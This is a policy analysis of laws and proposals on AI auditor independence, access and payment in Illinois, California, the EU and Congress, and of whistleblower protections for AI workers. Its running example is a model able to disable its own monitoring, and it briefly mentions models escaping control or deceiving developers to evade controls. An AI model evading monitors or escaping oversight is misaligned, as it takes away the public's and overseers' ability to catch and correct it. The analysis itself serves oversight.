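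OpenAI's agreements meet part of this. Several assessors are taking part and can reach their own conclusions, but Transluce can't publish all of its conclusions, and none has the same access as OpenAI's safety staff. Access also varies between assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, criticised the company for dictating different terms to each assessor.

Some differences in access are reasonable, since a team studying one training run doesn't need the same files as a team reviewing a set of tests. But equal access would protect auditors. As long as a developer negotiates with each auditor separately, it can give the next large assessment to the one that caused the least trouble, and the other auditors will notice. If every qualified group received the same access, a developer could not deny access to a critic without also denying it to the groups it liked.

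## Laws and proposals on who appoints and pays AI auditors

No law required OpenAI to admit auditors, so in November it could decide who they were, what they would see and what they could publish. Lawmakers have begun to limit that freedom. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have a yearly audit. California has written rules for auditors, and the European Union can send in experts it chooses. But both states leave developers to choose and pay their auditors.

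One case shows how these rules differ. A week before a developer releases a new model, its auditor finds that the model can switch off the monitoring system meant to catch it misbehaving. Fixing this would delay the release by a month or more, and the auditor wants the developer to renew its contract next year.

| Rule | Who must have an audit? | Who chooses and pays? | Who receives the report? | What can follow a bad one? |
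|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit law | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | Fines for any breaches it reveals |
| California's AB 1405 | Nobody | The client | The client | Nothing automatic |
| California's SB 813 | Nobody | The client | No rule | A court may take the audit into account |
| Article 92 of the EU AI Act | Any developer of a general-purpose model that the Commission decides to examine | The Commission | The Commission | Fines, restrictions or a recall |
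| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | The developer chooses, and the contract settles any fee | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | The Commission can investigate |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois House passed the audit law 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Later that month, DLA Piper (2026) described the law as the only AI law in the United States that required a third-party audit.

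The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

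The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act, which requires it to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow that plan, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and make no materially false statements about these risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The duty to report serious safety incidents to the state is in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the developer reported them all. The omission is odd because outsiders have few other ways to learn of an incident that a developer has not disclosed.

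Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares surely counts, but it is less clear whether a consultancy has one if it earns money by bringing the developer's models to its clients, as Accenture does with Anthropic's. The Act doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, and it doesn't stop auditors from reviewing systems they helped build. But the auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

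An auditor's main temptation to be lenient is the prospect of being hired again next year, which the ban on result-dependent fees doesn't address. A developer that paid this year's fee in full and then hired a more lenient auditor would probably have broken no rule.

The Act does much more to secure access. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking, but it can't refuse access. None of OpenAI's November agreements gives an auditor a legal right of this kind.

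So the auditor who discovers the faulty monitoring system would have a good chance of seeing the evidence. But the report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If the auditor delivered the report on the day of the discovery, the developer could release the model a week later and disclose the problem about three weeks after that. Neither the auditor nor the state could delay the release. State officials may ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version.

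The finding would still cause the developer some trouble. The Act excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer would struggle to use that excuse if it told the public its monitoring worked a few days after its auditor had written that it didn't. The developer might also have broken its own safety plan. The attorney general, who alone can sue under the Act, could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum for a first violation equals about 18 hours of revenue.

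These penalties are too small to make a large developer postpone an important release, but they are enough to make it prefer an auditor who writes vaguely. The Act doesn't license auditors, inspect their work or penalise them for a poor audit, so an auditor who described the fault as "an opportunity to strengthen monitoring" would run little risk under it.

### Will a compulsory audit be a serious one?

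Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but no equivalent exists for the safety of frontier AI. An auditor who spent months repeating the developer's tests and one who spent two weeks reading its documents could both claim to have met the requirement.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, expects many audits to be the cheaper kind. He and his colleagues concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, Jefferson Public Radio reports. He adds that this can make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need to bring about deeper changes. Managers who treat an audit as a formality will send the auditor to the legal department instead of the engineers.

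Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who heard evaluators' worries about access, thinks voluntary testing is the greater danger. She says companies may use it as a performance to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Her argument is compatible with O'Shaughnessy's. A law can force a reluctant company to have an audit, but making the audit thorough also requires a detailed standard and someone who checks the auditor's work. Illinois so far requires audits but has neither of these.

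The shortage of auditors makes superficial audits more likely. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that evaluating a model properly takes experts in fields as different as cybersecurity, privacy and mental health, and that auditors should also examine the company's internal incentives. Illinois asks auditors to demonstrate competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier safety. An accounting firm could probably meet this requirement by hiring a few specialists temporarily. That would help developers find an auditor by 2028, but the specialists might come from the same few nonprofits that already do this work.

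The briefing on Mondaq suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. This is sensible, since a trial could reveal faults early. Trials would also let a developer try several auditors and learn which was the most lenient, and the Act wouldn't require the developer to publish the results of trials held before 2028.

### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026.

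AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without being on it, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems an AI product needs in order to comply with state law. The rule isn't limited to frontier models. It probably doesn't cover most of the work of OpenAI's embedded assessors, because they are studying how models behave, not whether the company is obeying California law.

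The Act's standards of independence are stricter and clearer than Illinois's:

- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system or control that it helped to design or operate for the client.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
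- People working on an audit may not look for or accept a job with the client while it lasts.

The ban on self-review would keep a company such as Goodfire from auditing a training run it had helped to fix. The 12-month rule is meant to keep people from judging their own decisions or being lenient with recent colleagues. But it would also exclude a safety researcher who had just left in protest and knew where to look for problems.

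Before passing the bill, lawmakers weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, the auditor who discovered the faulty monitoring system could apply for a job with the developer right after finishing the audit. A well-paid job may tempt an individual auditor more than a renewed contract would, since the contract mainly benefits the auditor's employer.

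California also states that reasonable pay for the audit is not, by itself, a conflict of interest. It therefore lets developers pay their auditors but tries to remove other ties between them.

The auditor's report must describe each fault and, where appropriate, how to fix it. It must also list any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. The auditor gives the report to the client and need not send it to the state or publish it, so only the developer would have to be told what was wrong with the monitoring system.

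An auditor that left the fault out would breach its duty to exercise impartial judgement. After giving it a chance to put things right, the state could remove it from the register, and it would lose the right to carry out these audits in California. That would be a serious punishment, but somebody would first have to complain, and hardly anyone outside the two organisations would know about the omission. The law protects the auditor's own employees if they complain.

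Registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent. Applicants submit their contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative hearing on a draft of the bill that it was "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. She warned that a register without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited accounts and called the register a good first step. Bennett was right that a register can make a poor auditor look official. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the state to post a notice that registration is not an endorsement, though a client might not show that notice to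 the people it wants to reassure.

### A state credential and its value in court

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential, that of independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with more expertise. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as flexible. California's Government Operations Agency must decide what an IVO has to know, how it should manage conflicts of interest, and when the state should suspend it. Grounds for suspension will include misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results.

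Hiring an IVO may help a company if it is later sued. An auditor's compliance with a recognised standard will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A legal briefing on Mondaq says this wording is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

Earlier drafts gave certified developers much more legal protection. One made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer could have escaped liability by showing that its model was certified when the harm occurred. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove.

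Either of those rules would have put the auditor in the example under far greater pressure, because a developer facing a possible billion-dollar lawsuit would have had a very strong reason to get the certificate and to drop an auditor who withheld it over a faulty monitoring system. The final wording reduces that pressure, but it also gives developers less reason to hire an IVO, which matters because the scheme is voluntary.

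McNerney's law also raises the danger of capture. It requires the state to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help write the standards. The engineers will know things that officials don't, but they will also help decide how strict their employers' auditors must be. Including rivals gives some protection against a rule that favours one company, but not against a rule that is easy on all of them.

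On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought much of this timetable forward. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. The register should also open in 2027, though the original law gave the agency until 2029. The briefing on Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new deadline for the register. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

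### When the European Commission chooses the expert

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act goes further than any American law in separating auditors from developers. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to tell whether the developer is following the rules, or if the model may pose risks across the EU. The Commission can appoint experts to do the evaluation, and they must be independent of every AI provider. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. The article doesn't require the developer to pay for the evaluation.

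The Commission can also act on what the experts find. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

An expert appointed in this way would have no contract with the developer to lose and could report the faulty monitoring system freely, but probably wouldn't be there to discover it. Article 92 lets the Commission investigate when it has a reason to, but does not provide for regular audits. The Commission is therefore unlikely to have an expert at work in the week before a particular release unless something has already gone wrong.

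The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers more routine testing. Signatories agree to test models that pose systemic risks and to have qualified outside evaluators test them too. The developer chooses the evaluators. It can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if it searched early enough for evaluators and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search.

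The second exception is a realistic response to the shortage of auditors, but it could reward a developer for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The Commission would have to examine those terms as well as the number of applicants.

The Code's main advantage over the Illinois law is that a regulator learns of problems sooner. At about the time signatories release a model, they send the EU's AI Office a report on it, including the outside evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office could therefore read about the faulty monitoring system within days or weeks of the launch, although whether it did would depend partly on the confidentiality clause in a contract the developer had helped write.

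Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing Finland's foreign ministry. O'Shaughnessy thinks an international system will be very hard to create until the United States has a national one.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The first national arrangement in the United States is voluntary and has no legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Associated Press reported. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that released its model despite the faulty monitoring system and then replaced the auditor might embarrass the president, but it would face no penalty under the accord.

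The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would place outside evaluators inside the leading developers. OpenAI supports it, and Anthropic and Microsoft have put forward similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The article's questions for the next Congress include who would license the auditors and who would pay them.

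In November Trahan was reworking the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report on the new version, which would override only state laws less strict than it. The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Such an audit could begin long before a release, while there is still time to repair a monitoring system. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, since the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections.

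If Congress passes its own law, a developer may comply with the Illinois Act by complying with the federal law instead, but only if Illinois has approved that law and it requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors, according to DLA Piper. Large developers would still hire them. This resembles the British system for reviewing banks, in which the bank usually nominates the reviewer and the regulator can reject the choice. An auditor that hid the faulty monitoring system would risk losing its licence and all its American business. How much that risk deterred it would depend on how likely the government was to find out.

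OpenAI may sincerely support compulsory evaluators, but a rule can also help a large company by burdening its rivals. OpenAI already has four groups of outside assessors and the staff to deal with them, while a new competitor would have to find both. Broadband Breakfast reports that a September paper from CDT, co-written by its chief technologist Miranda Bogen, warned of such "regulatory moats" and of capture.

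The burden of audit costs depends on which companies a law covers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. The higher figure is 0.12% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the Illinois law covers. Staff time would add to that, but an expense of this size is unlikely to keep such a company out of the market. The same expense could ruin a startup with revenue of $2 million, so a law without a revenue threshold would be much easier to criticise.

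### What California's experts recommended

California may soon go beyond its September laws. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations drawn up with four experts, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies how to design regulation. According to Random Lengths News, they proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

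California would license the auditors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. CalMatters reports that experts also asked the state to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire them.

State assignment would protect the auditor in the example more than any other proposal in the United States. The developer couldn't withhold next year's contract, because the state would choose the auditor. The auditor would be safe as long as officials didn't also avoid auditors who caused trouble.

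Officials who assign auditors might prefer one whose reports wouldn't bring them into conflict with one of the state's largest employers. They could reduce this risk by choosing at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but frontier AI has few qualified auditors, and each needs time to learn how a company works. A fixed term of several years, with no renewal, might be a better compromise. The auditor would have time to learn, and would gain nothing by pleasing the developer as long as the state also barred the auditor from working for it outside the scheme.

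The experts also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud service meant to give more people access to computing power, so the surcharge would not make auditors more independent. A 10% surcharge, for instance, would add $100,000 to a $1 million audit. If the law let companies choose how thorough an audit to buy, the surcharge would slightly encourage them to buy a cheaper one. Auditors might benefit indirectly if CalCompute let them run large tests without asking developers for computing credits.

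The experts want the state to be able to order the emergency shutdown of an AI system when the company refuses to contain it. This may be their most important recommendation for the faulty monitoring system. An audit report sent to an official with that power would be much harder to ignore than one sent only to the developer. But a shutdown is an extreme measure, and officials might hesitate to treat a fault in an unreleased model as an emergency. A power to delay a release until the developer had fixed the fault and the auditor had tested it again would be more useful to them.

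None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills starting 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but neither would settle who picks the auditor. Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the conversation on independent evaluation. The experts' recommendations cover only catastrophic risk. CDT has objected that industry proposals with this focus may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The experts argue that a trained and credentialed profession could later test for other harms.

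### A common fund for auditors

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a shared fund for evaluators, so that developers stop paying them directly. She compares the current system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has endorsed the idea, though for now it is paying Accenture's Faculty directly.

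Suppose ten developers each need a $1 million audit every year, and the fund also pays a second team to repeat two of the audits in full. The fund would need $12 million a year. If companies contributed in proportion to revenue, one with half the industry's revenue would pay $6 million and one with 1% would pay $120,000. Small developers would get the same audit as large ones for much less, which would weaken the objection that audits protect the biggest companies.

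Contributions to the fund would also have to be compulsory, or nearly so. If a developer could withdraw its $6 million after a harsh report, the fund's managers would have a financial reason to choose lenient auditors, just as auditors had a reason to be lenient when developers paid them directly. Government money would help, but governments buy AI companies' products and want their investment, so they aren't neutral either.

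In Illinois, each large frontier developer currently pays its own auditor. The state's Act also charges these developers a proportionate share of what the state spends on administering the law. Legislators could extend that charge to cover auditors' fees, and the state could then pay the auditors.

Even with a well-financed fund, the auditor in the example would still be under pressure if nothing else changed, because the developer could ask for a different auditor next year and the fund would pay the replacement. The table below shows what the developer could do to the auditor after a critical report.

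| Arrangement | Replace the auditor next year? | Cut the auditor's pay? | Refuse access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law as it stands | Yes | Not because of the results, but it negotiates the next fee | No |
| Common fund; developer chooses the auditor | Yes | No | Yes |
| State assigns the auditor; developer negotiates the fee | No | Yes, by offering too little for a thorough audit | Yes |
| Common fund and state assignment | No | No | Yes |
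| Common fund, state assignment and a legal right of access | No | No | No |

A fund would mainly replace donations for auditors that take no fee from developers, such as METR. These auditors would benefit more from a legal right of access, such as the one Illinois has created. A commercial auditor with salaries to pay would benefit more from the fund.

The fund's managers would also have to decide which auditors to finance. Managers from the AI companies could deny money to a critic without any single company taking the blame, while managers from the evaluation nonprofits would be tempted to fund their friends. If evaluators shared their results, as Siegel-Singh has suggested, the managers would have some evidence of quality, though developers would resist sharing anything confidential.

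Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta before joining CDT, doubts that better auditors will be enough. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said in September, citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Even if an auditor with a guaranteed fee and position and full access clearly described the faulty monitoring system, the developer could still release the model under the Illinois law.

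## When the law protects an employee who raises a concern

An employee who knew about the faulty monitoring system could warn an official before the release, but the developer might then fire them. Most American employers may dismiss a worker for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids the reason. Laws against retaliation forbid only specific reasons, so a worker who is fired for correctly reporting a danger can still have no legal claim.

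### The elements of a retaliation claim

Whether a worker can win usually depends on seven questions:

1. Who made the report? Some laws protect only employees, while others include contractors, people who have left the company or relatives.
2. What was the report about? Most whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking. Few protect reports of dangers that are legal.
3. What did the worker believe? They don't usually have to be right, but they need reasonable grounds. An engineer who misreads an ambiguous log may qualify, while one who invents an incident won't.
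4. Who received the report? Regulators and managers usually count, and journalists usually don't.
5. What did the employer do? Dismissal, demotion and threats are typical forms of retaliation. A few cold looks in the corridor are not enough.
6. Did the employer do it because of the report?
7. What can a court order? It may be able to give the worker their job back, make the employer pay lost wages, or both.

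An answer against the employee on any of the first six questions normally ends the case. An employee with overwhelming proof that the company fired them for a report can still lose because they sent the report to the wrong person.

### How the burden of proof shifts

The sixth question is often the hardest. Suppose an engineer tells the state attorney general that her company concealed an escape by one of its models. A month later the company fires her, saying her work was careless.

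Many American employment cases would follow three steps. The engineer first offers some evidence of a link between her report and the firing, such as the short time between them. The company then gives a legitimate reason for firing her, without having to prove that it was the real one. Finally, the engineer must prove that the company fired her because of the report, and she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

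California presumes retaliation if an employer disciplines or fires someone within 90 days of certain protected activities, according to CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024). This makes the first step of a retaliation claim easier, but once the employer gives a legitimate reason, the worker still has to prove the claim.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, has a two-step test that is much better for the engineer:

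- She must show that her report was a contributing factor in the firing. It need not have been the main reason, and she only has to show that this is more likely than not.
- The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

Clear and convincing evidence makes something highly probable. Courts don't attach a number to it, but suppose it means 75%. A judge might think there is a 60% chance that the report contributed to the firing and a 65% chance that the company would have fired the engineer without it. These beliefs are compatible because a decision can have several causes. The engineer passes the first step and the company fails the second, so she wins. The company would have won if it had needed to show only that it was more likely than not to have fired her anyway.

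California's general whistleblower law uses the same two steps, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*. Wallen Lawson claimed that PPG, a paint manufacturer, had fired him for reporting his supervisor. He said the supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back from a shop. PPG said it had fired him for poor sales. A lower court ruled for PPG because Lawson couldn't show that this explanation was a pretext, but the Supreme Court decided that the law didn't require him to show that.

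### Dangers that break no law

The general law that Lawson used, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer has broken a federal, state or local law and reports this to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects employees who testify before a public body holding an inquiry, refuse to take part in something illegal, or are punished by the employer for a relative's report. An accountant at an AI developer could rely on it when reporting tax fraud.

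Many of the worst things an AI developer could do are not clearly illegal. For example, releasing a model that might help a stranger make a biological weapon is not necessarily a crime. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity" (quoted by LawAI, a legal research institute).

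In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who saw before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI's agents might break out and told a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that person. One federal whistleblower law covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. The federal laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

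Unlike most states, New York protects private-sector workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a danger to one person can be enough.

SB 53 narrows the gap in California partly by making more conduct illegal. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As in Illinois, the largest developers must also follow a published safety plan and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Any employee, whatever their job, who reasonably believes the company has broken one of these rules can report it under section 1102.5.

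If the plan says that no model will be released until its monitoring works, releasing one with faulty monitoring is a violation that an employee can safely report. But the developer writes the plan, and if it promises only to "take monitoring into account," its employees have much less to report.

### What SB 53 adds for reports of danger

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger when nobody has broken a law. This protection is narrower than it sounds.

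It applies only to a "covered employee", which the definitions published by FindLaw limit to someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), causing injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
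- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

LawAI finds it unclear which employees the law protects, and the courts may have to decide. A broad reading would include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of the model weights. A narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. An engineer who improves the chatbot's search function and happens to notice a serious fault may have no protection.

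Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible for protection. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes.

The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. As in Illinois, the risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping control.

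This leaves out some serious dangers. LawAI points out that if a criminal directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the attack doesn't count, however much damage it does. A chatbot that contributed to hundreds of suicides over a year would probably not count either, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. An employee also can't reach the $1 billion by counting a likely fall in a company's share price, since Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2025) lists a separate rule that lost equity value is not property damage.

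The employee doesn't have to prove that a disaster would have happened. But an engineer might think a fault could lead to a cyberattack costing anywhere from $200 million to $2 billion. She can't be confident that a judge would find her belief in a loss above $1 billion reasonable, and she has to decide whether to speak up without knowing how the judge would rule. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep people quiet.

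She must also choose the right recipient. The ban on retaliation, also published by FindLaw, protects her if she tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list the Office of Emergency Services, although companies must report their incidents to that office. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI thinks the term may not include members of Congress. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

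The procedural protections are strong for an employee who meets all these conditions. A judge can order a developer that loses to pay her legal fees, and many people couldn't otherwise afford to sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. She can also ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that could reverse a demotion while the case continues. To get one, she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the injunction would deter her colleagues from raising concerns. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction.

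An injunction that keeps an employee in her job may be worth more than any later payment, because she can continue to collect evidence and object. A lawsuit can take years, while a developer may release a model within weeks.

LawAI puts the official penalty at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for lacking both a proper set of remedies and a time limit for suing. The first criticism is partly right. SB 53 doesn't itself list back pay or reinstatement, but it lets employees use remedies from other California laws, and LawAI expects that they could recover damages.

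A report may achieve nothing even when the law protects the employee who makes it. According to LawAI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't break the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

### The European rules

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The Directive dates from 2019 and sets minimum standards that each member country must put into its own law.

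The EU Whistleblower Directive protects far more people than SB 53. Besides employees, it covers self-employed contractors, staff of subcontractors and suppliers, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, former workers and job applicants. It also covers colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 leaves out families, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

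To be protected, an employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the information they report is true. They can report to their employer or go straight to an authority. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. The channel accepts anonymous reports, and people who use it get the same protection as those who go to a national authority.

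The Directive's rule on cause favors workers even more than California's does. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation. The employer then has to prove that it acted on other, justified grounds. A worker can't sign away these rights in a contract.

Like section 1102.5, the Directive protects reports of breaches, not of every danger. But its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically violating them. The AI Act also gives developers whose models pose systemic risks broad duties to assess and reduce those risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Releasing such a model with a monitoring system known to be faulty could easily be a breach, so the gap between what is dangerous and what is illegal is smaller in Europe.

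For most people who build frontier models, the bigger problem is that they work outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office but would probably struggle to sue an American employer under Irish or French employment law.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give workers throughout the United States whistleblower protections specific to AI. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors.

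U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects two kinds of report. The first concerns security failures that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI. The second concerns an "AI violation", which may be a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the worker doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a law. The danger also doesn't have to threaten more than 50 people.

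A worker could report a concern to a regulator, law enforcement, the US attorney general, Congress or someone in the company with authority over the matter. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists firing, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment as forbidden responses, even after the worker has left. This could help a former safety researcher whose old employer warns other laboratories not to hire them.

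A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could then go to federal court if necessary. LegiTrack lists the remedies as reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including the costs of the case. If a researcher earning $400,000 a year was out of work for 18 months, double back pay would be $1.2 million before interest.

The bill would also cancel any agreement to give up these rights in advance. An employer couldn't rely on a clause requiring arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court, usually in confidence. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, counts this rule among the bill's strengths in its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), along with the reasonable-belief standard and the protection for internal reports. But Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, object that the bill leaves out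 unpaid academics and other outside testers, whose access a developer can cut off.

The bill has wide support but has made little progress. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill falls under the Committee on Health, Education, Labour and Pensions. Twenty-two organisations wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

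If a bill hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it, though they may find it easier to pass then. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that protection for AI whistleblowers could attract supermajorities. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster and 67 to override a veto, and Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new total there at 56 seats.

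States could fill some of the gap sooner. Connecticut has its own law protecting AI whistleblowers, but many of the largest developers are based in California. CalMatters reports that the experts who advised Governor Newsom in November recommended extending California's protections to contractors and former employees. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), did not include the idea among its main proposals.

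| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53, reports of danger | EU Directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can claim? | Any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Employees, contractors, former workers and others | Employees and contractors, current or former |
| What can they report? | Violations of law | Danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU rules, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security failures and poorly handled dangers |
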